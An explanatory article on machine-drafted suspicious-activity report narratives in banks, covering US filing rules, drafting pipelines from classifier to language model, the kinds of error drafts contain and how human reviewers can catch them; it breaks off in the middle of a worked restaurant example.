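# Human review of machine-drafted suspicious-activity narratives in banks

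## Suspicious-activity reports and the narrative inside them

A suspicious-activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank files about activity it suspects is criminal, such as money laundering or fraud. The bank sends it to its country's financial intelligence unit, an agency that collects and analyses these reports and makes them available to investigators. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Other countries use different names and tests for these reports. Australian banks, for instance, send suspicious matter reports to an agency called AUSTRAC. Most of a SAR consists of boxes and fields, but the narrative is free text in which the bank sets out who did what, when, where and how, and why it finds the activity suspicious. Software can now draft the narrative, which an employee then checks before the bank files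 the report.

### Who must file, and when

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has amended several times, requires suspicious-activity reports from banks, casinos, money services businesses (such as firms that transmit money or cash cheques), securities and futures brokers, mutual funds, insurers, loan companies and the government-sponsored housing enterprises. The requirement will extend to certain investment advisers on 1 January 2028, after FinCEN delayed the date by two years, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026).

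The Treasury regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, published in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to report a transaction conducted or attempted through it if the transaction involves at least $5,000, alone or combined with others, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of three things: the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise money that does; the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements; or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for that customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts. The phrase "has reason to suspect" extends the duty to a bank that formed no suspicion but held facts that should have raised one. Money services businesses have a lower threshold of $2,000. Bank supervisors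 add other rules, including a duty to report crimes by bank insiders whatever the amount.

The bank must file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect on that day, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must always file within 60 days. It must also telephone law enforcement immediately about an ongoing laundering scheme. The filing period begins only once someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious under the regulation, not when monitoring software flags a payment. That review must take no more than a reasonable time. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the chapter on these reports in the examination manual that federal bank supervisors share and publish through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), explains that review is needed because an innocent event, such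 as an inheritance or a house sale, can trigger an automated rule.

Bank staff may not disclose a SAR, or anything that would reveal that one exists, to the person it concerns. They must refuse to produce one even under subpoena, and must notify FinCEN of the subpoena. The law also protects the bank from civil liability for what it reports. A customer whom a narrative wrongly accuses will therefore normally never read it, and cannot point out the mistake. Customers can, however, explain themselves beforehand. National Law Review reports that FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed in a joint statement of 2 September 2026 that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, and may discuss dates, amounts and parties, as long as they do not reveal a SAR.

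### From alert to filing

The working process is longer than the regulation suggests. FinCEN divided it into six stages in a notice on paperwork costs, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request; Renewal Without Change* (2020), but cautioned that cases often return to an earlier stage and that banks don't have to adopt the scheme. A sample narrative in FinCEN's *Guidance on Preparing A Complete & Sufficient Suspicious Activity Report Narrative* (2003) helps illustrate the stages. It concerns a grocer, called John Doe, and his shop, Acme, Inc. Both deposited cash, cheques and money orders in two accounts, while Doe wired $25,000 at a time to a building-supply company in Dubai. Only the finished narrative is public, so the earlier steps described here are reconstructed.

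The process starts with an alert, a flag on a customer or transaction that has not yet been reviewed. A teller may raise one by referring a customer, but in large banks automated monitoring raises most of them. FFIEC describes typical filters that pick out cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or smaller ones that add up to a substantial sum within a couple of weeks. Doe's deposits would have triggered either filter. An employee then reviews the alert and decides whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive.

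If the alert is not dismissed, an investigator builds a case file containing the transactions, what the customer told the bank when opening the account, staff notes, earlier reports and outside search results. Doe's file would have shown that he described himself as a self-employed grocer and that his takings were out of line with those of similar shops nearby. The investigator records a conclusion, recommends for or against filing, and passes the case to the person or committee that decides. In a small bank, one employee may do several of these jobs. FFIEC calls the decision to file an inherently subjective judgement and tells examiners to test the bank's process rather than second-guess individual decisions. Many cases end without a report. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby group, 13 banks filed on an average of 42% of their cases. FinCEN relied on this survey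 and, lacking other data, applied the same rate to every kind of filer.

In FinCEN's scheme, work on the narrative begins only after a decision to file. Staff then choose the supporting documents, complete the form, write the text, submit the report electronically and store a copy. FinCEN assigns this work to clerical employees and assigns their direct supervisors "cross-checking all or a sample of the filings against their supporting documentation". That phrase covers the two human checks that matter once software writes the draft, which are the review of a report before it is filed and quality assurance, in which other staff recheck a sample.

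In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal banking agencies loosened what banks had come to treat as obligations when deciding whether to file a suspicious-activity report (SAR). *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) first addresses structuring, which means breaking up cash transactions to avoid the separate report a bank must file when cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. Transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR; it must have some reason to think the customer is trying to evade that other report. A bank does not have to record why it decided not to file, and if it chooses to, a short statement will usually do. The agencies also told banks that they need not run a separate review of a customer after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued.

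The agencies presented all of this as clarification that left the law unchanged. In practice it departs from the examination manual, which still tells banks to document both decisions to file and decisions not to file. FFIEC has put a notice above that text directing examiners to the newer answers. The change on structuring makes the narrative more important, because a series of $9,500 deposits is no longer a sufficient reason to file. In Doe's case the reasons would have to come from the rest of the pattern: same-day cash deposits in two accounts that together passed $10,000, out-of-state cheques from third parties, and the wires. The change on documentation makes mistakes harder to study later, because if a bank stops explaining its decisions not to file, reviewers have less evidence for identifying reports it wrongly dropped.

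### What the narrative must contain

FinCEN's 2003 guidance is still the basis of the standard, and FFIEC repeats much of it in Appendix L of the manual. The narrative should answer five questions (who, what, when, where and why) and describe how the scheme worked. The table shows these alongside the grocer's report.

| Question | What the bank should write | The grocer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Suspects' occupations, businesses and identification numbers, and any relationships among them | John Doe, self-employed owner of Acme, Inc., with a Virginia driver's licence |
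| What? | The instruments used, the source and destination of the money, account numbers | Cash, cheques and money orders in; wires out to a named company's account |
| When? | When the bank first noticed the activity, how long it lasted, individual dates and amounts | Nine wires totalling $225,000 between 17 January and 21 March 2003 |
| Where? | Branches and any foreign jurisdiction | The Bank of Anan in Dubai |
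| Why? | How the activity departs from what the bank would expect of this customer and of similar ones | Volumes too large for a grocery store in that area |
| How? | The method, with linked steps told together | Deposits mostly just below $10,000, then a $25,000 wire at the end of a week |

FinCEN also suggests an order for the narrative. The introduction states the suspected violation and mentions earlier reports on the same person; the body gives the facts, usually in date order; and the conclusion covers what the bank has done since, such as closing the account. In 2003 FinCEN barred attachments because clerks keyed the text in by hand, but a bank may now attach a single spreadsheet of transactions of up to one megabyte. The bank must still write the narrative and may not simply put "see attachment".

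A bank does not have to investigate or prove a suspected crime. FFIEC leaves that to law enforcement and tells examiners that they should generally not criticise a bank's interpretation of the facts. It is much stricter about the facts themselves, because inaccurate information or a disorganised narrative can make further analysis difficult or impossible. A reviewer therefore has to check details in the draft against records, such as whether a wire went to Dubai on a given date, and also judge whether the pattern should be called "structuring", which takes knowledge of the customer and of the trade.

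Even the model text contains a mistake. In the grocer's report, the deposits to the business account range from $4,446 to $9,729, but the same sentence puts 22 of the 33 between $9,150 and $9,980, and both cannot be right. FinCEN took most of its samples from real filings and removed the identifying details, so the mistake may be the bank's or may have been introduced during editing. An attentive reader can see the contradiction without opening the case file, but would need the deposit records to tell which number is correct. The mistake probably doesn't matter much, since every figure is under $10,000 and the suspicion is the same either way. A material error is one that could change whether a bank files a report, who is accused in it, or what an investigator at the authority does with it. A wrong account number for the company in Dubai could well be material, and a reader couldn't detect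 it from the text alone.

### What investigators do with it

FinCEN's analysts use the reports to look for patterns across banks, and other agencies search the database directly. Whoever first opens a report has the narrative and perhaps a spreadsheet. The bank must keep the rest of the supporting documentation for five years and hand it over on request.

In an interview for Adams & Reese's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* (2026), Maisha Horton, who helps lead the Atlanta field office of the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation division, said that in large districts her division downloads thousands of SARs every month and its teams have to sort them quickly. The narrative matters most in that sorting. "The SARs that tell a story are the most impactful," she said, whereas a complete form with a bare phrase such as "suspected money laundering" gives an investigator little to work with.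 She wants to see a timeline, a comparison with the customer's stated business, and some sign that the bank considered other explanations. She also advises banks to repeat account numbers and other identifiers in the narrative, because investigators often search the narrative text.

This is one official's view, reported in an article by a law firm that advises banks, and it includes no measurements, but it suggests how errors do damage. A wrong digit in an account number can hide a report from the investigator who searches for that account, or bring it up in a search about somebody else. A fluent but wrong story can do a different kind of harm because, by Horton's account, a clear story gets a report to the front of the queue. She also complained that banks that file defensively, mainly out of fear of their examiners, bury the useful reports under the rest.

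### How many reports, and how much time for each

FinCEN's latest annual figure is 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops*, a summary of the review that FinCEN released in April 2026. The previous year's figure was 4.7 million, or about 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Both totals cover every kind of filer. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which also draws on FinCEN, gives calendar-year 2025 counts of 2.193 million for banks and credit unions and 4.105 million for all filers. Fiscal and calendar 2025 share nine months, so the dates can hardly explain the gap of some 700,000 reports between the two all-filer totals. The total that Forvis Mazars calls a record is also below the 4,367,197 that FinCEN (2024), in a renewal of its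 2020 notice, counted for calendar 2022. The published statistics apparently count different things, so comparisons between them are unreliable.

FinCEN estimates the work at an average of 1.98 hours per SAR. It calculated the figure in 2020 using the 2,751,694 reports from 2019, and kept it in 2024 because no public comment had offered data to contradict it. FinCEN allowed 20 minutes for deciding whether a case merits a first report, 3 minutes for a case that continues an earlier one, and 25 minutes for writing up each decision not to file. Review and these write-ups account for about 3.2 million of the 5.46 million total hours. The write-ups alone, which the agencies have since declared unnecessary, made up about a quarter of the total. The remaining time, for writing, checking, submitting and storing the reports, comes to roughly 49 minutes per report, though FinCEN expected complex reports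 to take several times as long as standard ones.

Banks consider FinCEN's estimate far too low. A Bank Policy Institute survey put the time at 21.41 hours per report, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN underestimates time required to file suspicious activity report*. The difference may be partly because FinCEN left out running monitoring systems, reviewing alerts and assembling cases. The institute, a lobby group, also has an interest in a high number. FinCEN's time estimates are assumptions based on industry input and features of the filings, and they do not show how long a supervisor spends checking one narrative against its records.

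Most narratives are short. In 2019, about 44% had no more than 2,000 characters, which FinCEN counts as half a page, and another 39% fit on one page. When FinCEN sampled the filings of two large non-bank institutions, it found that 94% of the long narratives were long because they listed transactions that the filer appeared to have tracked automatically. If software also writes the prose around those lists, the reviewer must check its account of the facts as well as the transactions.

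A reviewer's performance is usually measured by the catch rate, the share of errors in drafts that the reviewer finds and corrects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, can lower this rate. Neither can be measured from filing statistics, which count a report with an undetected error the same as a correct one. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which errors were in the drafts before review.

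## How a model's classification becomes a drafted narrative

Some errors in a machine-drafted narrative originate before drafting begins. The last in a chain of programs writes the draft, and each program works from the previous one's output. A wrong judgement early in the chain can therefore reach the reviewer as a fluent account of a crime that did not happen.

### From transaction to draft

The table shows a typical chain, though products differ in how many of the steps they cover. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025), a research review, describes much the same sequence.

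| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Transactions, customer details, watchlists | Alerts, each with the rule or score that triggered it |
| Classification | The alert, the customer's history, links to other accounts | A probability that the activity is suspicious, and one or more typologies |
| Gathering the case file | The alert and its typology; the bank's own systems, earlier reports, news | A bundle of records, often with a summary |
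| Drafting | The bundle, the typology, the classifier's reasons | A narrative in the bank's format |
| Human review | The draft and the records behind it | An approved report or a closed case |

The first step has to narrow a very large number of transactions to the few that look suspicious. According to *Technology*, a page on HSBC's website, the bank monitors about 980 million transactions a month and filed nearly 137,000 suspicious-activity reports in 2025, or roughly one for every 86,000 transactions. Monitoring rules are an imprecise way to find so few cases. Nie and colleagues put the false positives from rule-based systems at more than 95%, which presumably means the share of alerts that turn out to involve innocent activity.

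A classifier is a statistical model that developers train on past cases to learn which features went with the ones staff judged suspicious. For each new alert, it estimates the probability that it is suspicious, and the bank chooses the level above which a case goes forward. It may also assign a typology, a named pattern of financial crime such as structuring or elder exploitation. Many systems then attach an explanation to the score. SHAP, a common method, divides the score among the inputs to show how much each one raised or lowered it. For the grocer in FinCEN's sample report, the largest contributions might come from the number of deposits just under $10,000 and the wires to Dubai.

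Software then collects the records. *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (The Paypers, 2026) describes an agent from FIS, a company that supplies banks with their core software. The agent first compares the alert with the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour, to distinguish a seasonal rise in cash from deposits deliberately kept below the reporting threshold. FIS cites research that analysts spend 40% to 60% of their investigation time assembling data, and vendors promise the largest savings at this step. The draft is limited to the records the software retrieves, so if a teller once noted that the grocer had sold a delivery van for cash, a search that misses the note leaves that explanation out of the draft.

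### Templates and single prompts

The simplest way to write the draft is to fill in a template. A bank might use this sentence for structuring cases: "Between [date] and [date], [customer] made [number] cash deposits below $10,000, apparently to avoid a currency transaction report." The software copies each value from a field in the case file, so it can't invent events, and a reviewer can check every value against its field. But the accusation is part of the fixed wording, so the person or software that picks the template also decides what the customer is accused of. Templates also work poorly for cases with several suspects in different roles.

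With a single prompt, the software instead sends the case data and instructions to a language model, which returns the whole narrative. Hummingbird, a firm that sells software to compliance teams, tried this with ChatGPT on made-up cases. Its co-founder Jesse Reiss reports in *Our Explorations with AI Narrative Generation* that the drafts looked reasonable but described events that were not in the data. Telling the model not to add facts and giving it more information both had little or no effect. Different wordings of the prompt also produced very different narratives.

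When the Hummingbird team supplied a narrative from an earlier, similar case, the model almost stopped inventing details, because it copied the old text's structure and inserted the new facts. Reiss still rejected the design, arguing that investigators would have to check every detail as long as any might be wrong, and that this would take longer than writing the narrative themselves. The company turned instead to a tool that checks narratives written by people.

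Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025) report a similar experience with GPT-4 and Claude 3 in *Co-Investigator AI*. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases but unreliable ones for cases with several subjects, overlapping typologies and long transaction histories, and checking the unreliable drafts used up the time saved in writing. Neither account gives error counts. Reiss's is undated, though its screenshots are from December 2023, and both concern models that developers have since replaced several times. The two accounts explain why designers moved away from the single prompt, but they are poor evidence of how a current model would perform.

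One response is to give the language model less freedom. *Suspicious activity reporting (SAR)*, a page by the AI software vendor DataRobot, describes a workflow that gives the model the classifier's explanations as a structured file of labelled values. DataRobot calls this file the model's source of truth and summarises the resulting text as a statement that variable A exceeds threshold X and so indicates fraud. The model then has less room to invent a branch visit, but it depends heavily on the classifier. An input can raise a score merely because it was common among past suspicious cases, and the narrative then presents that correlation as a reason to suspect this customer. DataRobot itself lists inaccurate flagging, and the inaccurate reports that result, among the risks.

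### Co-Investigator AI: several linked agents

Co-Investigator AI, which Naik and colleagues published in September 2025, divides the job among agents. Each agent is a program that performs one task, often by calling a language model, and passes the result on. The system is among the most fully described of its kind.

The system first converts the raw alert data (transactions, account details, customer identifiers and risk signals) into structured summaries. A separate model then finds and masks names and other confidential details so that the bank does not send them to an outside language model. The system restores these details before they go into the draft, so the investigator can read a narrative about a named person.

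The crime-type agent runs next, and much of the later process depends on its output. One part scans structured records and free text for broad warning signs, such as unusual account access, odd payment behaviour or possible exploitation. The other part is a tree-based classifier. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer is over 70 and whether a new payee appeared this month. Methods such as random forests and gradient boosting combine the results of many trees, which is usually more accurate than using one. Naik and colleagues' models use the warning signs, historical data, transaction patterns and links between people and accounts to produce a ranked list of one or more typologies for each case, with a confidence score for each typology.

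A planning agent reads this list, together with any input from the investigator, and decides which specialist agents to start. There are seven of these:

- transaction fraud, which looks for payment patterns that suggest fraud;
- payment volume and velocity, for unusually large or frequent payments;
- country risk, for links to high-risk or sanctioned places;
- textual content, for anomalies in customer messages and transaction notes;
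- geographic anomalies, for activity in unlikely locations;
- account health, for signs that somebody has compromised or misused an account;
- disputes, for suspicious patterns of claims.

Naik and colleagues call these agents "typology detection agents", although most examine a particular kind of evidence and could serve several typologies. In the grocer's case, the planning agent might start the ones for payment volume and country risk. Another agent can search news reports, sanctions lists and regulators' advisories.

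The narrative agent combines all of this into a draft. It prompts the language model to write out its reasoning in steps (chain-of-thought prompting). The agents attach confidence scores that reflect the strength of the evidence. The system also keeps separate stores of regulations, past narratives with their outcomes, and patterns previously seen in each typology.

A compliance validation agent checks the draft before an investigator edits it. It uses a language model to assess whether the text is coherent, and applies rules to find mismatches between the narrative and the specialist agents' findings, including findings that the narrative omits. It compares amounts, dates, jurisdictions and identities with the original parsed data, and looks for elements that regulations require. It also checks the draft for consistency with previously approved narratives. If it finds a problem, a feedback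 agent refers it to the investigator, whose corrections feed into later drafts.

Comparing the narrative with parsed data should help catch copying mistakes. If the narrative gave the grocer's wires as $52,000 each instead of $25,000, the validation agent could check the text against an independent number. It has no comparable reference for whether the activity was suspicious. Suppose the classifier wrongly ranks elder exploitation first. The planning agent starts specialists on that basis, the narrative agent writes up what they find, and the validation agent compares the text with those same findings. The two may well agree, because both follow from the same wrong ranking. A specialist that found nothing unusual could still weaken the case for exploitation, but Naik and colleagues give no figure for how many wrong drafts the validation agent stops.

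Naik and colleagues' testing before release has a related weakness. They scored drafts against narratives written by investigators, partly by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the similarity. This measures how closely a draft resembles a good report, but not whether the system would produce an equally good-looking report on an innocent customer, because the reference set contains no cases where the right answer was not to file. They do reject what they call an "approve-and-go" approach and expect people to refine every draft. Six investigators rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness.

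### How a wrong classification becomes a confident story

A hypothetical florist makes six cash deposits of between $8,900 and $9,700 in the middle of February. A classifier gives the case a probability of 0.72 and labels it structuring. The software then collects the deposit records and drafts the sentence "Between 10 and 17 February the customer made six cash deposits, each below $10,000, in a pattern consistent with structuring." A reviewer who checks the dates and amounts will find no errors, but the draft omits the 0.72 probability and the fact that she sells most of her flowers around Valentine's Day and made much the same deposits a year earlier.

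The number of such drafts depends on both how rare reportable cases are and how good the classifier is. In another invented example, monitoring produces 10,000 alerts, and 500 of them deserve a report. The classifier finds 80% of the 500 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500.

| | Deserve a report | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Passed on for drafting | 400 | 475 | 875 |
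| Not passed on | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |

The classifier labels 94% of the alerts correctly, yet 475 of the 875 drafts, or 54%, describe activity that the bank should not report. The same software writes these and the 400 sound drafts, in the same confident tone. Another 100 cases should be reported but get no draft, so a reviewer who reads only drafts will never see them.

If a share *p* of alerts deserve a report, and the classifier finds a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of drafts that should not exist is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]. In the example, catching all 500 true cases would lower this share only from 54% to 49%, while cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would lower it to 19%. A vendor's "false positive rate" needs a definition, because this classifier's rate is 5% if it means the share of innocent alerts that were flagged and 54% if it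 means the share of flagged alerts that were innocent.

These numbers are not especially pessimistic about the software, since the 46% of drafts that deserve a report is close to the 42% average filing rate in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. But under the older process, most staff had not yet written a narrative when they dropped a case. If software drafts one for every case the classifier passes on, it will write an accusation against each innocent customer in the queue.

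Some researchers have tried to tie the text more closely to evidence. *SCAFDS* (2026) sets out a design for fraud between banks in which the language model may call a transaction suspicious only if the transaction's SHAP value exceeds a set threshold. A claim about a suspicious relationship must correspond to a specific link between banks whose value exceeds a second threshold. An auditor can then trace each statement to a number, but that number measures how much an input influenced the classifier, and it can be high even when the classifier is wrong. The florist's deposits would probably pass such a test easily.

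*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a design that addresses the problem more directly. A language model recommends whether to escalate an alert. It must cite its evidence and list separately what supports the recommendation, what contradicts it and what is missing. The system then makes small, plausible changes to the case and tests whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly. In the florist's case, it might add last February's deposits and check whether the suspicion of structuring falls.

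The system was much better at citing evidence than at deciding which alerts to escalate. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations and 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its statements, but only 0.62 for its escalation decisions. That last score is an F1, which combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of deserving cases that the system found. If those two shares were equal, nearly four in ten escalations would have been wrong. The invented classifier above would score 0.58, although the comparison is loose because F1 also depends on how many deserving cases a test contains. A reviewer who checked the citations for a wrongly escalated alert would usually find them genuine.

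### Decision first or draft first

In DataRobot's workflow, as in FinCEN's scheme, the decision comes before the narrative. The analyst reviews the case, looks for more information if necessary and makes the final determination. Once the analyst has confirmed that determination, the language model writes the narrative. In the example above, an analyst who recognised all 475 innocent cases would leave the software 400 reports to write instead of 875.

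The separation is incomplete, though, because DataRobot's analyst still sees the classifier's assessment before deciding, in a machine-written summary of why the alert fired and how likely the activity is to be truly suspicious. The software can also explain either outcome, why an alert was suspicious or why it wasn't, so a persuasive explanation is not evidence that the analyst decided correctly.

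Other products give a recommendation or a draft before a person makes the decision. Oracle's agents collect evidence, recommend decisions and write a narrative on each alert for the investigator to use, according to The Paypers' *Oracle offers GenAI agents to fight financial crime*. These narratives are summaries of alerts, and a bank would not necessarily file them as written. The FIS agent evaluates activity against known typologies and gives the analyst a recommendation with its reasoning, according to The Paypers' *FIS and Anthropic deploy agentic AI for financial crimes*. Co-Investigator AI comes closest to producing the finished document, because it gives the investigator a structured draft of the report itself. Naik and colleagues describe no point at which a person decides to file before the narrative agent writes.

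It matters whether the decision to file comes before or after the draft, because software that writes a narrative for an undecided case presents the argument for filing and isn't also asked to present the argument against. The investigator must then both check the text and decide whether to file at all, and approving the draft settles both at once. If the decision comes first, a person has at least considered the innocent explanation before reading a polished argument for suspicion.

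There is also a reasonable case for drafting first. A draft that links each statement to a record gives the investigator an organised way into a large file, and it may include a transaction that a hurried person would have missed. Designers could also require it to include contrary evidence. Experiments, rather than legal principle, are needed to show which order leads to fewer mistakes. *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Law360, 2024), by lawyers at Jenner & Block, calls the filing decision "squarely a task for compliance staff and leadership" while recommending AI for first drafts. Either order fits that description, as long as a person formally decides.

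### Which institutions say they use it

Public statements from named institutions are mostly about pilots and early deployments. Many describe AI in investigations without saying whether it writes the narrative the bank files.

In May 2026, Amalgamated Bank in New York announced that it was one of two institutions piloting the FIS agent, which FIS developed with the AI company Anthropic (Amalgamated Bank, 2026). It said its investigators would keep full authority over decisions, including SAR filings. FIS (2026) named the other institution as BMO, a Canadian bank, and listed better SAR narratives among the agent's aims. By October, FIS had put the agent on sale to any US bank and Amalgamated was deploying it. Amalgamated expects to cut the time spent preparing narratives by more than 80% and the time spent investigating escalated cases by about 98%. The Paypers notes that the bank projected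 these figures by comparing its current workflow with the agent's expected capabilities. Each statement in the agent's output links to its source, and no case can close until an analyst confirms it.

Starling Bank in Britain has automated more of the process. Its agent investigates an alert, produces the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). An alert can lead to a report to the National Crime Agency, but Starling has not disclosed how far people review the agent's decisions, and its description mentions documentation in general, not a drafted report. If the agent wrongly closes an alert without a human check, there is no draft for a reviewer to correct.

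The best official evidence of trials comes from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, listed ten participants in a generative AI testing programme, including HSBC's local bank, Standard Chartered, Citibank and Bank of China (Hong Kong). HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) includes AI-powered suspicious transaction reporting among its example uses, but does not match banks to uses. The first cohort ran from early 2025 to 31 October 2025, and HKMA (2025) describes its work as technical trials. Preparation time for the reports fell by 30% to 80% in the tests, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. This wide range probably covers quite different tasks, and the figures may exclude the time a reviewer needs to check the result.

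Other large banks have been less specific. HSBC has announced that it will work with Google Cloud to detect financial-crime risks earlier, using generative and agentic AI. In a McKinsey report that The Tribune summarises in *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer and former head of compliance, Hans-Georg Beyer, said that "all judgments remain with our team". McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, says it has seen human processing time in investigations fall by more than 40%. It also says that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists, but the florist's draft would also do well on a checklist that asked for dates, amounts and a typology.

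The evidence is thinner still for payment and fintech firms. Naik and colleagues write that they have deployed their validation agent in production, and their six raters worked for what they call a leading global fintech company, which they do not name. Australian banks have evidently gone beyond trials. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it* reports that AUSTRAC officials met several banks to urge more careful use of AI in these reports, and privately reprimanded one major bank, which has not been publicly named either.

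## The errors drafts contain and which of them matter

AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, told Australian banks that the agency does not want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports, according to The Decoder. A low-quality report might give a wrong date, accuse the wrong person, or consist of phrases that would fit any customer. These faults differ in whom they harm and how badly, and some are much easier for a reviewer to spot.

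### Six kinds of error

| Error | Example | Who suffers, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount, date or party | One wrong digit in an account number | The agency misses the report when it searches for the account. A wrong party brings a stranger under suspicion |
| Invented event | A branch visit that never took place | The customer stands accused of conduct that nobody saw |
| Omission | A payment abroad, or the customer's explanation for it | Without the payment, the agency loses a lead. Without the explanation, the customer loses a defence |
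| Wrong typology | Money laundering, where a relative was draining a pensioner's account | The agency looks for the wrong crime, and a victim may appear as a suspect |
| Claim stronger than the evidence | "The customer laundered drug money", where the file shows only unexplained cash | The customer faces a graver accusation, and the agency may put the report ahead of better ones |
| Stock wording | "The activity is inconsistent with the customer's expected profile" | The agency learns nothing about this customer, and the bank gets a name for useless reports |

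*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on American companies' regulatory filings, separates invented numbers from invented attributes, comparisons and trends. Invented comparisons are a particular risk in a SAR because the narrative should explain how the customer differs from similar ones. For example, a model might write that a grocer's takings are three times those of nearby shops when nobody has checked what those shops take.

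Fabricated facts get the most attention of any drafting error. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out what a bank should demand of software that handles alerts, and makes "no fabricated facts in a drafted narrative" the hard safety floor. A draft can meet that standard and still mislead by omitting important facts. Maisha Horton of the Internal Revenue Service told Adams & Reese that her division does not expect banks to conduct full investigations, only to identify where investigators should begin. Omitting a wire transfer can remove that starting point, and omitting an explanation can send an investigator to find out something a teller already knew.

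Overstatement often begins with the classifier, as in the florist's case, where the draft left out the classifier's probability. FinCEN gives banks no guidance on how to include such probabilities in a narrative, according to *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026). A bank can therefore leave the number out without breaking any specific instruction, but the agency then can't tell a marginal case from a strong one.

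Stock wording does little damage in any one report but more when thousands contain it. Thomson Reuters predicts that AI agents will cause a surge in SARs and add more noise than usable intelligence. Horton warned that a sudden rise in low-value reports after an enforcement action may also make the bank's internal controls look weak, even though the bank meant the extra reports as a remedy.

A model can also pick up facts, as well as phrasing, from the documents it is trained on. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) further trained Mistral 7B, a small, older language model, on about 1,000 examples of professional financial writing. They then had the original and retrained models summarise 240 passages, some synthetic and some from company reports. The original model invented currency amounts in 5.4% of its summaries and the retrained one in 82.5%. Some figures, such as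 an operating cash flow of $1,011 million, recurred in summaries of unrelated material. A bank that trained a model on its own past narratives might get drafts in its house style but with other customers' amounts in them, although a larger model might well do better. Hummingbird, by contrast, found that giving ChatGPT one earlier narrative as an example almost stopped it from inventing details. But supplying an example with each case is a different technique from retraining a model on many examples, and the success of one may not carry over to the other.

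### What a reviewer needs in order to see them

An attentive reader can notice some errors from the draft alone, such as dates out of order, a total that doesn't match its parts, a paragraph that could describe any customer, or a leap from unexplained cash to drug money. The reviewer has to compare the draft with the case file to find a wrong account number, a missing wire, or a conversation the file doesn't record. Other errors can be found only with knowledge from outside the file, such as how much cash a restaurant of a given size normally takes.

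A reviewer who only reads the draft for sense will catch only the errors visible on the page, which are often the least harmful. A total that contradicts the individual deposits usually changes neither the suspect nor the suspicion, as in FinCEN's sample report on the grocer. A stock phrase wastes an investigator's time but adds no new accusation against the customer. Errors that change who is accused, or whether the bank should file the report at all, tend to be plausible sentences or omissions. The main exception is overstatement, such as an unsupported reference to drug money, which is both easy to see and very damaging.

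A reviewer can compare the draft with the file in two directions, which find different errors. The first is to take each statement in the draft and look for the record behind it. This should expose wrong amounts and invented events, and it is quicker when the software links statements to their sources, as Amalgamated Bank's does. It can't expose omissions, because a wire transfer left out of the draft has no sentence to check. To find those, the reviewer has to start with the records and check whether each important one appears in the draft, which means doing much of the reading that the software was supposed to save.

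Even a full comparison of the draft with the file depends on which records the reviewer has. If the reviewer sees only what the software retrieved, a branch note that the search missed will be absent from both the draft and the file. The reviewer can then learn of the note only from outside the file, although it is in the bank's own systems.

Invented events can also be hard to identify because often no record contradicts them. If a draft mentions a telephone call and the file contains no note of one, either the model made up the call or an employee forgot to record it. The reviewer may have to ask the employee.

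Claims about quantity can be hard to check even when they contain no number. Li and Liu sort invented figures by how easily a computer could detect them. A program can find "USD 1.3 billion" by its format, but it has to compare "growth of 11%" with the source. Detecting a phrase such as "maintained stable debt levels" requires understanding what it implies. The equivalent in a SAR is "unusually large for a business of this type", which the customer's own records can't confirm because it is a comparison with other businesses.

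### A restaurant owner's deposits

In an invented case, a restaurant owner makes 14 cash deposits in six weeks, each slightly above or below $9,000, totaling $126,400. He then sends two wires of $48,000 each to an overseas company he has never paid before. After the fifth deposit, a teller asks about the cash and writes a branch note. The owner says his insurance covers no more than $10,000 in cash on the premises, so he deposits his takings before they reach that amount.

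The software produces this draft: "Between 2 March and 10 April the customer made 14 cash deposits, each below $10,000, totalling $162,400. When staff asked about the source of the cash, he refused to explain. The activity is consistent with structuring."

| Error in the draft | Kind | Who suffers most | What a reviewer needs to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
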